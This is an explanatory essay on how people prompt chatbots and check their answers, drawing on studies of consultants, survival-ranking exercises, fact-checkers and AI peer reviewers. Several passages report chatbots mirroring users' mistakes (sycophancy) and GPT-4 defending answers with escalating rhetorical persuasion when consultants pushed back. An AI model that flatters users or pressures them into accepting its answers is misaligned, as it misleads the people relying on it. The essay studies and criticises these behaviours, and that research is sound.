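Rudyk and colleagues chose six models whose training data predated the February 2024 release of the tasks, to reduce the risk that a model had already seen the solutions. All six are now old, so the results show how the usefulness of a technique changed between two generations of models, but not how useful it is with a model released in 2026.

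In an earlier study by Khojah and colleagues, which Rudyk and colleagues partly replicated, adding examples and a statement of the inputs the function should expect had the clearest effect on whether the code worked. Both add information about the task that the model would otherwise have to infer. Neither assigning a role nor asking for step-by-step reasoning had a statistically significant effect on correctness. A list of available software packages also adds information, but it had no significant effect either.

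Knowledge at Wharton also reports poor results for roles. When six models answered graduate-level questions in science, engineering and law, giving them expert personas didn't consistently improve accuracy and sometimes lowered it. The role may therefore have contributed little to the success of Ghosh's checklist, although Ghosh didn't test its parts separately.

Some researchers still regard prompting as a valuable skill. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* compares it to spreadsheet modelling in the early years of the personal computer, and argues that such a skill can determine how much a tool raises productivity. *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation* (2025) found that prompting techniques added little with larger models, but only once people had written the prompts carefully and checked them with experts. The two views are compatible if what matters is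 knowing the task well enough to describe it, and that knowledge should stay useful longer than any particular wording.

### The Boston Consulting Group experiment

Better answers don't help much when the model is wrong and the user doesn't notice. A 2023 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues included a task on which GPT-4 failed. They randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy, to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after a brief overview of prompt engineering, according to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026).

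The researchers used two kinds of assignment. The first involved developing and marketing a new product. Consultants who had GPT-4 for this assignment completed 12.2% more subtasks, worked about 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 32% higher.

The second assignment was a brand strategy case beyond the model's ability. Consultants had to reconcile figures in a spreadsheet with subtle clues in interview notes. GPT-4 processed the figures correctly but missed a crucial point in the interviews, and many consultants adopted its wrong conclusion.

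| Group | Correct on the strategy case |
|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% |
| GPT-4 and the prompting overview | 60% |

The two groups with GPT-4 averaged about 65%, which is 23% below the group without it. The BCG Henderson Institute, the firm's research arm, reports the same 23%.

The trained group did worse than the untrained one, but that difference is less certain than the harm from GPT-4. If the researchers divided the consultants evenly between the two assignments and the three groups, about 126 people in each group did the strategy case. The 10.6-point gap between the trained and untrained users would then have a standard error of about 6 points, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in 13. The 24.5-point gap between the trained users and the consultants without AI would be about 4.5 standard errors, which is too large for chance to plausibly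 explain.

On the same assumption, the 95% interval for the overview's effect runs from a loss of about 22 points to a gain of about 1. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the lesson did harm, but fairly good evidence that it didn't solve the problem.

The lesson covered GPT-4's limitations as well as prompting, according to BCG's report, and the firm found it puzzling that people who had received it did considerably worse on average. Perhaps learning to prompt made consultants more willing to use GPT-4's analysis, or perhaps their better prompts produced a more convincing version of the wrong answer. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) lists the experiment among those that measured reliance without separately measuring whether people doubted an answer or tried to verify it, so it's hard to choose between the explanations.

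The lesson may also have changed how readily people accepted GPT-4's output without changing their discrimination, meaning their ability to tell when it was right and when it was wrong. The BCG Henderson Institute reports that people did best on the creative new-product assignment when they didn't try to improve what GPT-4 had written. Accepting its output more readily would therefore have helped them on that assignment and hurt them on the strategy case. To measure discrimination, the researchers would have needed a set of similar cases, with GPT-4 right on some and wrong on others.

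GPT-4 is several generations old, and a newer model might well solve the case. But later research on warnings fits the BCG result. A review by Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings about AI errors had the weakest and most mixed effects of the interventions it covered. A consultant who knows that GPT-4 has limitations still has to work out whether they affect the case in front of her. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail looked more promising.

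### Directing the model and judging its work

Some courses now teach evaluation as a skill of its own. Rick Dakan and Joseph Feller, two professors who worked with Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, divide what they call AI fluency into four skills. Delegation is deciding which work to give an AI system. Description is explaining to the system what you want, which covers most of prompting. Discernment is judging what comes back, and diligence is taking responsibility for how you use the system, such as by being honest about the AI's part in the work.

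Dakan and Feller (2025), in *The 4Ds*, divide discernment further into three kinds. Product discernment means judging the quality of the output, including its accuracy and relevance. Process discernment means looking for logical errors or lapses of attention in how the AI reached its output. Performance discernment means judging whether the AI communicates in a way that suits the user. Only product discernment corresponds closely to evaluation as this field measures it. Someone could be very particular about a chatbot's manner and still accept all its factual claims.

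Dakan and Feller describe discernment and description as a continuous feedback loop. But people may get better at directing a model without checking its work more often. For its AI Fluency Index, Anthropic (2026) looked for both directing and checking in 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026 (a footnote gives the year as 2025).

The framework lists 24 behaviours, 11 of which are visible in a chat. A Claude model identified which of the 11 appeared in each conversation. The researchers then compared the 1,209 conversations in which Claude produced an "artifact", such as a document, code or an interactive tool, with the 8,621 in which it didn't.

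| Behaviour | Difference when Claude produced an artifact |
|---|---|
| Clarifying the goal | +14.7 points |
| Specifying a format | +14.5 points |
| Providing examples | +13.4 points |
| Iterating on the work | +9.7 points |
| Questioning the model's reasoning | −3.1 points |
| Checking facts | −3.7 points |
| Identifying missing context | −5.2 points |

People who wanted a finished product gave more direction and visibly checked less. Anthropic offers three explanations. Users may assume that work is finished because it looks finished. They may be making things where factual precision matters less, such as a screen layout. Or they may be checking elsewhere, for example by running the code or showing a draft to a colleague.

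The last explanation is serious because the study counted only checks that appeared in the conversation. If the traveller asked Claude for a packing guide and then looked up the bag limit on the airline's website, her conversation would not show that she had checked. Running a program is also often a better test of it than asking the chatbot to explain its reasoning. Researchers could watch people's screens in a follow-up study to see whether they checked elsewhere, much as Liu and colleagues did with logs of clicks and scrolling.

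Another result from the index seems to suggest the opposite. In 85.7% of the conversations, people built on earlier replies instead of accepting the first one. Compared with people in the other conversations, they were 5.6 times as likely to challenge Claude's reasoning and four times as likely to point out missing context.

These findings don't show that teaching people to iterate also teaches them to evaluate. A longer conversation has more room for every kind of behaviour, and people may both iterate and question more when a task matters to them. Conversations with artifacts had more iteration but less questioning, so the two don't always go together. Anthropic notes that its findings are correlations, and it plans to test whether encouraging iteration leads to more critical evaluation.

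The company was also studying its own product. It used its own models to classify the behaviour, and Dakan and Feller, who developed the framework, are co-authors of the report. Its first piece of advice to users is to stay in the conversation, which is reasonable but also means more use of Claude. The report describes its limitations in detail, including that its sample probably leans towards early adopters. It is indirect evidence about training, because nobody taught these users anything as part of the study.

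### Prompts that serve evaluation

A user can also write a prompt to make an answer easier to judge. Anthropic suggests instructions such as "Push back if my assumptions are wrong" and "Tell me what you're uncertain about". People told Claude how they wanted it to interact with them in only 30% of the conversations in Anthropic's sample. A user can also ask for the best argument against an answer, or for the source of each claim.

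Asking the model for a counterargument may raise a point the user hadn't considered. Asking it to state its confidence in each claim may show her which ones to check first, provided it states lower confidence in the claims it gets wrong. A source gives her something outside the chat to check the answer against, although she still has to open it and judge it.

Asking for an explanation is riskier than asking for sources. In the studies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, source citations were associated with less reliance on wrong answers, while explanations alone could increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. They suggest that a source makes an answer easier to check, whereas an explanation can make it feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. If so, an instruction like "explain your reasoning" could make a reader more willing to accept answers without making her better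 at telling right ones from wrong ones.

The trial by Koyuturk et al. tested whether people could learn to write prompts of this kind and whether doing so improved their decisions. The 60 participants were 50 years old on average and had little experience with chatbots. Each completed four survival exercises, ranking items by how useful they would be in an emergency. They first ranked the items alone, then discussed their ranking with GPT-4o and submitted a final version.

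After two of the four exercises, everyone watched a video on AI literacy that mentioned sycophancy. Then 28 of them saw a second video on the general prompting guidelines, and the other 32 saw one that taught them to watch for sycophancy and write prompts that counter it.

The researchers compared the participants' rankings and the chatbot's advice with rankings by experts. According to the experts, a participant's initial ranking included, on average, about two items that didn't belong there. For every four additional wrong items a participant started with, the chatbot recommended roughly one more of them. When the chatbot repeated more of a participant's errors, both its advice and the participant's final ranking were worse.

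The specialised training reduced one kind of agreement between the chatbot and participants' mistakes. After the training, the odds that the chatbot would put a participant's wrong item in exactly the same position fell by about 74% compared with the control group. The 95% interval runs from 27% to 91%, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The specially trained group had also started with more agreement of a related kind, in how the chatbot ordered the wrong items, so some of the fall could be a return to normal.

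But the chatbot carried over participants' wrong items just as often as before, though in different positions. Neither kind of training measurably improved participants' final rankings. In the analysis that tested for an effect of training, only the quality of a person's first ranking significantly predicted the quality of the final one. Koyuturk and colleagues describe the reduced mirroring as an improvement in the advice, but they don't report that the advice agreed more with the experts overall.

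With 60 people, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. Everyone learned something about sycophancy and there was no untrained group, so the trial only compared two courses. It also didn't record which of the chatbot's suggestions each person accepted, so it can't show whether anyone became better at telling good advice from bad.

Koyuturk and colleagues offer a technical reason why prompts that ask for criticism have limited effect. A language model is more likely to reuse items that already appear in the conversation, whether or not it tends to please the user. A participant who types in her ranking and then asks for criticism has already given the model her errors. She might do better to ask for the model's ranking before revealing hers, so that she can compare the two independent answers. The trial didn't test that step separately.

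### Asking the model "are you sure?"

The simplest prompt for checking an answer is to ask the chatbot whether it is sure. Its reply is weak evidence because it comes from the same model, with the same training and usually the same conversation behind it. If the model learned an outdated bag limit, asking again doesn't give it the new one. A different model can also miss an error. When Schwartz and colleagues asked GPT-4 to assess the dangerous treatment plan that GPT-3.5 had written, GPT-4 approved it.

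The reply can also depend more on how the user asked than on whether the answer was correct. A model that tends to agree with its user may withdraw a right answer when asked "are you sure?", because the question suggests that the user thinks the answer is wrong. A model may also defend a wrong answer.

Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, describes a study in which 72 BCG consultants tried to validate GPT-4's output during a problem-solving task. The model's replies often contained more persuasion instead of a correction, and they defended its answers more intensely the harder the consultants pushed back. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, reports that the whole study included 244 consultants and that the model's replies added appeals to credibility, logic and emotion.

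Although the reports are recent, the education writer Stephen Downes points out that the model dates from 2023. Newer models may respond differently to a user's challenge. Downes also doubts that the task had one correct answer, and if it didn't, the model's original analysis wasn't necessarily wrong. The study is better evidence that a model can respond to a challenge with a confident defence of its answer than of how often this happens, or how often the defended answer is wrong.

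A good test would challenge right and wrong answers alike and count how often the model stood by each. A hypothetical case shows why both counts matter. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right, and a user asks "are you sure?" after each one. The chatbot stands by 90% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones:

| Reply to "are you sure?" | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share right |
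|---|---|---|---|
| Stands by the answer | 72 | 16 | 82% |
| Withdraws the answer | 8 | 4 | 67% |

Before asking the chatbot to confirm an answer, the user could expect the answer to be right 80% of the time. A confident "yes" raises that to only 82%, and an answer the chatbot withdraws is still right two times out of three. If she rejected every withdrawn answer, she would avoid four errors and lose eight good answers. Asking would be more useful if the chatbot withdrew most of its wrong answers and few of its right ones, but a user can't tell from a single reply whether it does.

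Asking in a new chat, without mentioning the first answer, at least keeps that answer and the user's doubts out of the conversation. If the two answers differ, at least one is wrong or incomplete, but matching answers may both repeat the same mistake from the training data. Walsh advises organisations to train employees to check AI output outside the chat. The traveller, for example, could look up the current bag limit on the airline's website.

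## Deciding which answers to check

Looking up one bag limit takes the traveller about a minute, but looking up every claim in a chatbot's packing guide could take her longer than writing the guide herself. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) cites an estimate that 88% of utterances in information-seeking tasks contain a claim worth checking. Nobody can check that much, so part of judging AI answers is choosing which claims to check.

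### A rule for when a check pays

A check is worth doing when

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the answer is wrong, d is the chance that the check finds the error if there is one, L is the loss that finding it would avoid, and c is the time or money that checking takes. (This c is unrelated to the c that measures readiness to accept.) L and c have to be in the same unit, and minutes work well.

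Suppose an answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, and a five-minute check finds 80% of errors. If an undetected error would waste 600 minutes, the check saves 0.05 × 0.8 × 600 = 24 minutes on average, far more than it takes. If the error would waste only 60 minutes, the check saves 2.4 minutes on average and isn't worth doing. For the check to break even, the chance of error must be about 1% when an error wastes 600 minutes and about 10% when it wastes 60.

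The traveller can check the bag size in a minute, and doing so almost always settles the question. If a wrong size would delay her by an hour at the airport, she should look it up even if there is only a 2% chance that the chatbot is wrong.

At work, an error often harms someone other than the person who skipped the check, so someone who counts only her own time will check too little. The rule also assumes that a check never makes a right answer look wrong. A careless check can do that, and when nearly all the answers are right, there are many right answers to misjudge.

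People can also vary how long they check. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking as a search in which a reader needs five minutes on average to find an error if there is one. Each extra minute is worth less than the one before, because the reader has probably found the error already if it exists. In Lijo's example, an undetected error costs 600 minutes and repairing a detected one costs 10. The reader should stop when the chance that she has missed an error falls to 5 ÷ 590, or about 0.85%. His formula gives these checking times:

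| Share of AI drafts with an error | Best checking time | Share of finished work with an error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0.5% |

As the AI improves, this reader gets faster, but her finished work doesn't get more accurate until errors are so rare that she stops checking altogether. If checking took less effort, her work would get more accurate straight away.

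The model also estimates the time lost by misjudging p. If the AI is wrong more than about 8.5% of the time, a reader who underestimates its error rate tenfold saves about 12 minutes per draft but loses 33.5 minutes overall once someone has dealt with the extra errors. A reader who overestimates the error rate tenfold loses only about 7 minutes. Lijo therefore recommends leaning towards suspicion, although his model leaves out the losses from rejecting right answers.

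All of this is theory from one independent researcher, and the constant in the last column depends on his assumptions about how quickly people find errors. Lijo's only new experiment used an AI reviewer instead of people. When he told it that the drafts had a tenth of their true error rate, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it had the true rate, and the share of briefs in which it missed a wrong figure rose from zero to 22.5%.

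### Estimating the chance of an error

A chatbot's overall error rate is a poor estimate of p for a particular answer. Yazan and colleagues encountered this problem when they looked for questions that chatbots get wrong. They started with a public collection of questions for which users had rated two models' answers as bad, but newer models answered most of them correctly.

One question that still caused trouble was which global investment firm had recently committed to a $5 billion fund for India in 2025. No firm had, but several sources described deals that met some of the conditions. The researchers wrote five more questions with conflicting sources or easily missed details, and chatbots failed on those too. A model's p can therefore be close to zero on last year's hard questions but high on a new question that combines several conditions.

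The chance of an error can also vary within a single reply. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes an AI system that looks for mistakes in published AI research. Human researchers confirmed 263 of the 316 mistakes it flagged in a sample of papers, so about 17% of its flags were wrong. But it found only 60% of the 90 mistakes that researchers had planted. A reader could reasonably trust most of the flags but shouldn't assume the list is complete.

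The education writer Tim Dasey reports in *Skill With AI is More About Critical Doing Than Critical Thinking* that he hasn't found many fictitious citations lately in the "deep research" modes of chatbots. This is one user's impression, and a real source may still not support the claim it is cited for.

The most relevant estimate of p comes from checking a sample of answers to the kind of question one asks. The sample must be large to show that errors are rare. If someone checks 100 answers and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be about 3%. Lijo calculates that someone would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.85%.

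Few people will do that, so they need some idea of which kinds of claim tend to be wrong. Blanchard and colleagues found no study that compared how closely people examine AI answers in riskier and safer subject areas, so it is unclear whether people check answers in riskier areas more closely without being taught to.

### How the cost of checking changes behaviour

An early set of experiments suggests that people do respond to the effort and benefits of checking described in the rule. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) asked people to find which of four possible exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested the right exit about 80% of the time. Across five studies with 731 participants, the researchers varied the size of the maze, how the AI explained its suggestion, and the reward for a right answer.

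People accepted more wrong suggestions on medium mazes than on easy ones, where they could check by solving the maze themselves. On the hardest mazes, highlighting the AI's route reduced over-reliance, because people could follow the line and see it cross a wall. Highlighting made no clear difference on easy or medium mazes. Written directions ("left, up, right") were harder to follow and didn't reduce over-reliance compared with giving no explanation.

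In a small exploratory test, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. In another study, raising the bonus from 1 cent to 50 cents per maze also reduced over-reliance. Similarly, people solving Shaw and Nave's puzzles rejected more wrong answers when they had pay and feedback.

However, every wrong route in these mazes contained a visible illegal move. A chatbot's explanation of an outdated bag limit may contain nothing that looks wrong, so reading it closely wouldn't help much. A link to the airline's current rules would make the error easier to find.

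Yazan and colleagues studied how people check answers in a more realistic setting. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that answered three correctly and three incorrectly. A button beside the chatbot opened a web search, and a browser extension recorded the pages people visited.

Most people checked either all of the answers or none of them. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited websites other than AI tools for all six questions, 63 did so for none, and 54 (27%) did so for only some. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to check, but whether an answer was right made no measurable difference to whether people checked it.

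In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verify what a chatbot tells them, and 51% said they do so selectively. One participant described checking more when an error would matter more, when they knew less about the subject, or when the answer seemed illogical.

In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, even the people who checked answers didn't clearly benefit. Visiting more non-AI websites wasn't associated with higher accuracy. The researchers had taken the chatbot's wrong answers from common misleading search results, so a quick search could easily lead people to the same mistake. In terms of the rule, c was low, but d was also low.

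Participants' guesses about which questions were difficult for the chatbot didn't help them much either. When they thought a question was difficult for it, they were more likely to look for the answer elsewhere and to reject the chatbot's answer. But this made them reject right answers about as readily as wrong ones.

An interface can sometimes provide a better signal. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared several displays of a model's uncertainty. With the display that covered the whole output, people checked outside sources less when the model was right than when it was wrong, as the rule recommends. Another display reduced checking, and one participant explained that the tool already seemed to summarise all the key information.

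People may also misjudge how much time an AI answer takes to use. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), participants expected AI to save 55.7 seconds on simple tasks, but it saved only 7.5. They predicted their unaided time fairly accurately. With AI, they expected to take about 43 seconds but took 86, including about 38 spent reading and processing the reply. Working out a sum like 27 + 56 is quicker than asking AI for the answer and then deciding whether to check it.

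### Why rare errors are easier to miss

A more accurate model gives people fewer errors to find, but they may also miss a larger share of them. Psychologists have studied this mostly in visual search, where people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray image of a bag. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, cite experiments in which making targets rarer raised the share people missed from 10% to 30–40% or more. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage search in which cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the share of targets people missed. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too, and drivers are less likely to notice road hazards when hazards are rare, as *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports.

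Caruso and colleagues explain that when targets are rare, people mostly need stronger evidence before they report one, and don't become worse at telling targets from other things. They may also stop searching sooner. This is partly sensible, since "nothing there" is usually the right answer, but it becomes dangerous when a miss does far more harm than a false alarm.

Suppose a reader switches from a model that is wrong 10% of the time to one that is wrong 1% of the time, and she misses 10% of the old model's errors but 35% of the new one's. Out of 1,000 answers, she would let through 10 errors with the old model and between 3 and 4 with the new one. She is still better off with the new model, but a tenfold drop in the model's errors has cut the errors in her work only about threefold.

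It is less certain whether readers of AI text behave this way. Caruso and colleagues cite several tasks in which the effect appeared only when people learned after each decision whether they had been right. In some tasks without this feedback, people did the opposite and began to count more borderline cases as targets. Chatbot users rarely get feedback on every answer, but they notice some failures and may take it as a sign of success when nothing goes wrong.

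People who label data for AI systems do work closer to reading and judging. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports a study in which individuals missed more than half the targets when only 10% of items were targets. Combining several people's judgements raised the miss rate in that condition, because the typical person was wrong about each target.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested 36 people who used an AI agent to write code. The agent produced either correct code, code with a defect that made the checks fail, or code with a "silent" defect that passed them. Participants often missed silent defects while feeling highly confident, but they readily identified faulty code when the failure was visible.

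An obvious error may also make people more careful afterwards. In the researchers' earlier interviews, one person said that a citation to a non-existent article "snapped me out of it", but the interviews didn't show how long this caution lasts. The experiment also didn't vary how often the agent was wrong. A direct test would give two groups the same wrong answers, mix in many right answers for one group and few for the other, and compare how many wrong answers each group caught.

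The effect is also hard to train away. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven changes meant to reduce it, including slower responses and a second searcher. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also caused more false alarms. Someone who uses an accurate model may do better by deciding in advance to look up every drug dose or legal deadline than by waiting for an answer to seem suspicious.

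### Could the models do the checking?

Dasey argues that AI literacy courses train people to be an audience for AI output when they should teach people to direct AI's work. He calls the neglected skill "critical doing", which includes deciding whether to use AI, dividing a task into parts, describing what a good result would look like, and redirecting the AI as it works. Research tools already have verification steps and newer models criticise their own drafts, so he expects people's advantage to shift from verification to direction and design.

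Some of this critical doing depends on evaluation. Dasey includes understanding acceptable error rates, which takes some sense of p and L. He also includes recognising when an AI's suggestion is technically correct but wrong for the situation, which means judging whether an answer is fit for its purpose. The disagreement is about whether models can take over the search for ordinary mistakes.

AI systems can already find many errors cheaply. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems review them. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors for about 30 cents a paper, while the worst, a commercial reviewing tool, caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. A person would struggle to match that speed and price, so a second model is worth using on a long document.

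The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. For example, Litvak had removed one paper's statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. Chatbot answers can also leave something out, such as the weight limit for the traveller's bag.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) reports a lower detection rate, as AI reviewers found about half of the injected errors. The researchers created these errors on purpose, so neither result shows how well one model would find mistakes that another made on its own.

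### Whether two models make the same mistakes

A second model helps most when it catches errors the first one misses. Litvak describes the errors the models find as only partly correlated, and the gain from 71 to 93 supports that. Running the same model again found no additional errors, so a different model is the better choice.

But the models still miss many of the same errors. Litvak lists nine runs of general-purpose models, which individually missed between 29% and 64% of the errors. If their misses had been independent, fewer than one error in 1,000 would have been missed by all nine, but the general-purpose models together missed 9 out of 100. Some errors are evidently hard for all of them, so agreement between several models is much weaker evidence than it would be if their misses were independent.

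Yazan and colleagues' experiment supports the same conclusion for factual questions. People who consulted more AI sources were more accurate when the chatbot was right, but consulting more made no significant difference when it was wrong. The researchers had chosen questions that tend to confuse chatbots, so a second chatbot may often have repeated the first one's mistake.

### Who decides when the models disagree

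When a second model objects to an answer, someone has to decide which model is right. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, but GPT-5.5 made 512 comments in catching 71 planted errors. Some of the other comments may have been fair criticisms of the original papers, but a person would have to read them to find out.

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), expert scientists examined AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals and found objections that rested on misquoted text or ignored the supplementary material. One AI reviewer objected to a number in the main text, 281. The expert opened a supplementary figure and saw that the number was a typing error for 69,281.

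Models also have trouble deciding when a check is worthwhile. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) gave seven models 74 scenarios in which they could pay to test a collaborator before relying on it. Testing wasn't worth the price in 32 of the scenarios, but six of the models persistently paid for it. Gemini did so in 26 of the 32 and Claude Sonnet in 29.

A second model can still help a person decide where to look. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong. A second model flags 70% of the wrong answers and, by mistake, 10% of the right ones. Applying the earlier five-minute check, which finds 80% of errors, gives these results:

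| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 130 | 870 |
| Wrong answers among them | 35 (27%) | 15 (1.7%) |
| Minutes saved per check if an error costs 60 | 12.9 | 0.8 |
| Minutes saved per check if an error costs 600 | 129 | 8.3 |

When an error wastes 60 minutes, it is worth checking the answers the second model flags, but not every answer. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) formalize this approach in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*. Their algorithm uses a low-effort automatic check to accept or reject some outputs and leaves others for the user to check with more effort. In tests on mathematical reasoning and sequential decisions, it was about as reliable as using the higher-effort check on everything, and took much less effort overall.

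When an error wastes 600 minutes, the person should also check the 870 answers that the second model didn't flag. The errors left among them may be unusually hard to spot, but checking saves at least as much time as it takes even if she finds only half of them.

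## How to check an answer

Rereading a chatbot's packing guide won't reveal an outdated bag limit, so the traveller has to compare the answer with something outside the chat. A thorough check has seven steps:

1. Write down what you expect.
2. Split the answer into separate claims.
3. Pick the claims on which your decision rests.
4. Open the cited source and see whether it supports the claim.
5. Look for independent sources.
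6. Recompute or test whatever you can.
7. Ask what is missing.

Few answers could do enough harm if wrong to justify all seven steps. The evidence is strongest for opening sources and looking for independent ones, because researchers have taught those habits in classrooms and measured the results. The other steps rest more on common sense.

### One answer, checked step by step

Suppose a school librarian asks a chatbot whether her school should give up class time for lessons on judging websites. The reply below is invented, but the two studies behind it are real, and the chatbot has linked to both:

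> Yes. In a Stanford trial with about 500 high-school students, those who took six 50-minute lessons doubled their scores on a test of spotting dubious websites. A 2025 meta-analysis of 64 controlled studies confirms that lessons like these work in every school. Five hours of class time will be enough for your students to judge websites on their own.

Before reading the reply closely, the librarian writes down what she expects. She thinks such lessons probably help a little, and that a good answer would tell her how much, compared with what, for how long and at what cost. The note takes a minute, and she'll use it later to check for what the answer left out.

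She then splits the answer into claims and considers what would change if each were wrong:

| Claim | If it were wrong |
|---|---|
| The trial had about 500 students | Little would change, unless the real number were tiny |
| Six lessons doubled students' scores | She would lose her main evidence for the lessons |
| The meta-analysis pooled 64 controlled studies | Little would change |
| Such lessons work in every school | They might fail in hers |
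| Five hours will be enough | She would have to plan for more |

Splitting an answer into claims helps because a mostly correct answer can still contain an error that matters. If each of five claims had a 95% chance of being right, and the errors were unrelated, all five would be right only about 77% of the time. In FE News' *When the Answer Is One Prompt Away, Teach Students to Question it*, Oleksii Reutov of the software company SoftServe makes the same point about tasks with several steps.

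The librarian skips the numbers of students and studies and checks the other three claims. The first link leads to a Stanford news article, *It doesn't take long to learn how to spot misinformation online* (Andrews, 2022), which confirms that students who took the lessons did twice as well at the end of the semester as they had before.

The second link leads to a real paper, *Judging a text by its author* (Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner, 2025), which does pool 64 controlled studies of lessons in judging sources. But the abstract doesn't support the claim, so checking only whether the chatbot made up the reference would miss the error. The average effect was g = 0.42, meaning that people who had the lessons scored 0.42 standard deviations higher than people who hadn't. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with lessons would beat about 66% of those without. The results varied so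 much, though, that Fendt and colleagues expect the effect in a new study to fall anywhere between −0.33 and 1.17. On that estimate, roughly one study in seven would find an effect below zero, so the lessons don't work in every school.

The librarian also wants a source from outside Stanford, because Stanford researchers both wrote the lessons and ran the trial. Fendt and colleagues work in Munich. Fendt has tested lessons of this kind himself, but he had no part in the Stanford trial. His group compared four approaches and found the largest effects for the one the Stanford lessons use. Their paper therefore supports a weaker claim, though not the strong one the chatbot made.

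A reader can check some of the answer with arithmetic alone. Six lessons of 50 minutes do take five hours. "Doubled" means little without a starting point, since a rise from 5% to 10% is also a doubling. Andrews reports that the students finished with only half of the possible points, so they must have started with about a quarter.

The important omission is that students still lost half the points after the lessons, so the trial gives no reason to think five hours will be enough. The librarian can use her note to find other gaps. The teachers in the trial had training beforehand, which adds to the cost. The answer also leaves out how much students in ordinary classes improved and how long the gains lasted. She may still decide to run the lessons, but she would plan for more practice, set aside time to train teachers, and test her students afterwards.

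### How fact-checkers read

The Stanford lessons teach lateral reading, which means leaving a page or answer to check its claims and origin in independent sources. The name comes from the browser tabs that fact-checkers open side by side. *Lateral Reading* (Wineburg and McGrew, 2017) compared ten professional fact-checkers with ten historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates. The study included historians because they evaluate sources for a living. Participants thought aloud as they judged live websites and could leave a page whenever they liked.

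In one task, participants read articles on bullying from two organisations with similar names. The American Academy of Pediatrics has 64,000 members. The American College of Pediatricians, which split from it over adoption by same-sex couples, has an estimated 200 to 500. Another task used minimumwage.com, which describes itself as a project of a nonprofit research institute. A public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels ran both the site and the institute.

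| | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for judging the College's site (0 to 2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| Average time before leaving the College's article, among those who left | 32 seconds | 88 seconds | 100 seconds |
| Average score on minimumwage.com, before any hint (0 to 4) | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.52 |
| Traced minimumwage.com to the public relations firm | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 40% |

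One fact-checker spent eight seconds on the College's article before searching for the organisation's name. When he returned to the article, he recognised that its advice against singling out any group of students was aimed at programmes to protect gay children. He said he would never have known this from the article alone. Sixty per cent of the students thought the College was the more reliable of the two organisations.

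Seven of the ten historians commented on the article's references and took citations to real journals as a sign that they could trust it. The librarian would have made a similar mistake if she had accepted the chatbot's claim just because the meta-analysis existed.

Leaving the page isn't enough if the search is poor. One historian searched only for minimumwage.com, typed with a space in the name. All the results came from the organisation she was investigating, and after another fruitless search she went back to reading its site. Fact-checkers looked over the search results before clicking on one, which the researchers call click restraint, according to Stanford News' *Stanford scholars observe 'experts' to see how they evaluate the credibility* (2017).

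The groups were small, and Wineburg told Stanford News that they were "the opposite of a random sample". He and McGrew also chose websites whose owners weren't what they seemed, which favours people who routinely look up owners. Still, the differences were very large. Two of the historians also read much like the fact-checkers, so the habit isn't confined to one profession. *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (McGrew and Wineburg, 2019), a peer-reviewed version of the study, reports the same pattern.

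### Teaching people to read laterally

Students can pick up the habit within a few hours. *Lateral reading* (2021) reports that college students learned in an online course to evaluate internet sources critically. Earlier in-person lessons in fact-checkers' strategies had also made school and college students better at it.

*Improving college students' fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* (Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) compared civics classes at a public university that had lessons in lateral reading with classes that didn't. The 136 students who had the lessons spent six sessions learning and practising how to find trusted coverage of a claim, trace the claim to its original source, investigate that source, and start again if they got stuck. Afterwards, they were more likely than the 94 other students to read laterally and to judge correctly whether information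 was trustworthy. Each of the four instructors taught both kinds of class, so differences between teachers can't easily explain the result.

Brodsky and colleagues didn't know whether the improvement would last. Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues later compared 316 Canadian school pupils who took a similar course with 287 who had the same teachers but didn't take the course (*Instruction Increases Canadian Students' Preference for and Use of Lateral Reading Strategies*, 2023).

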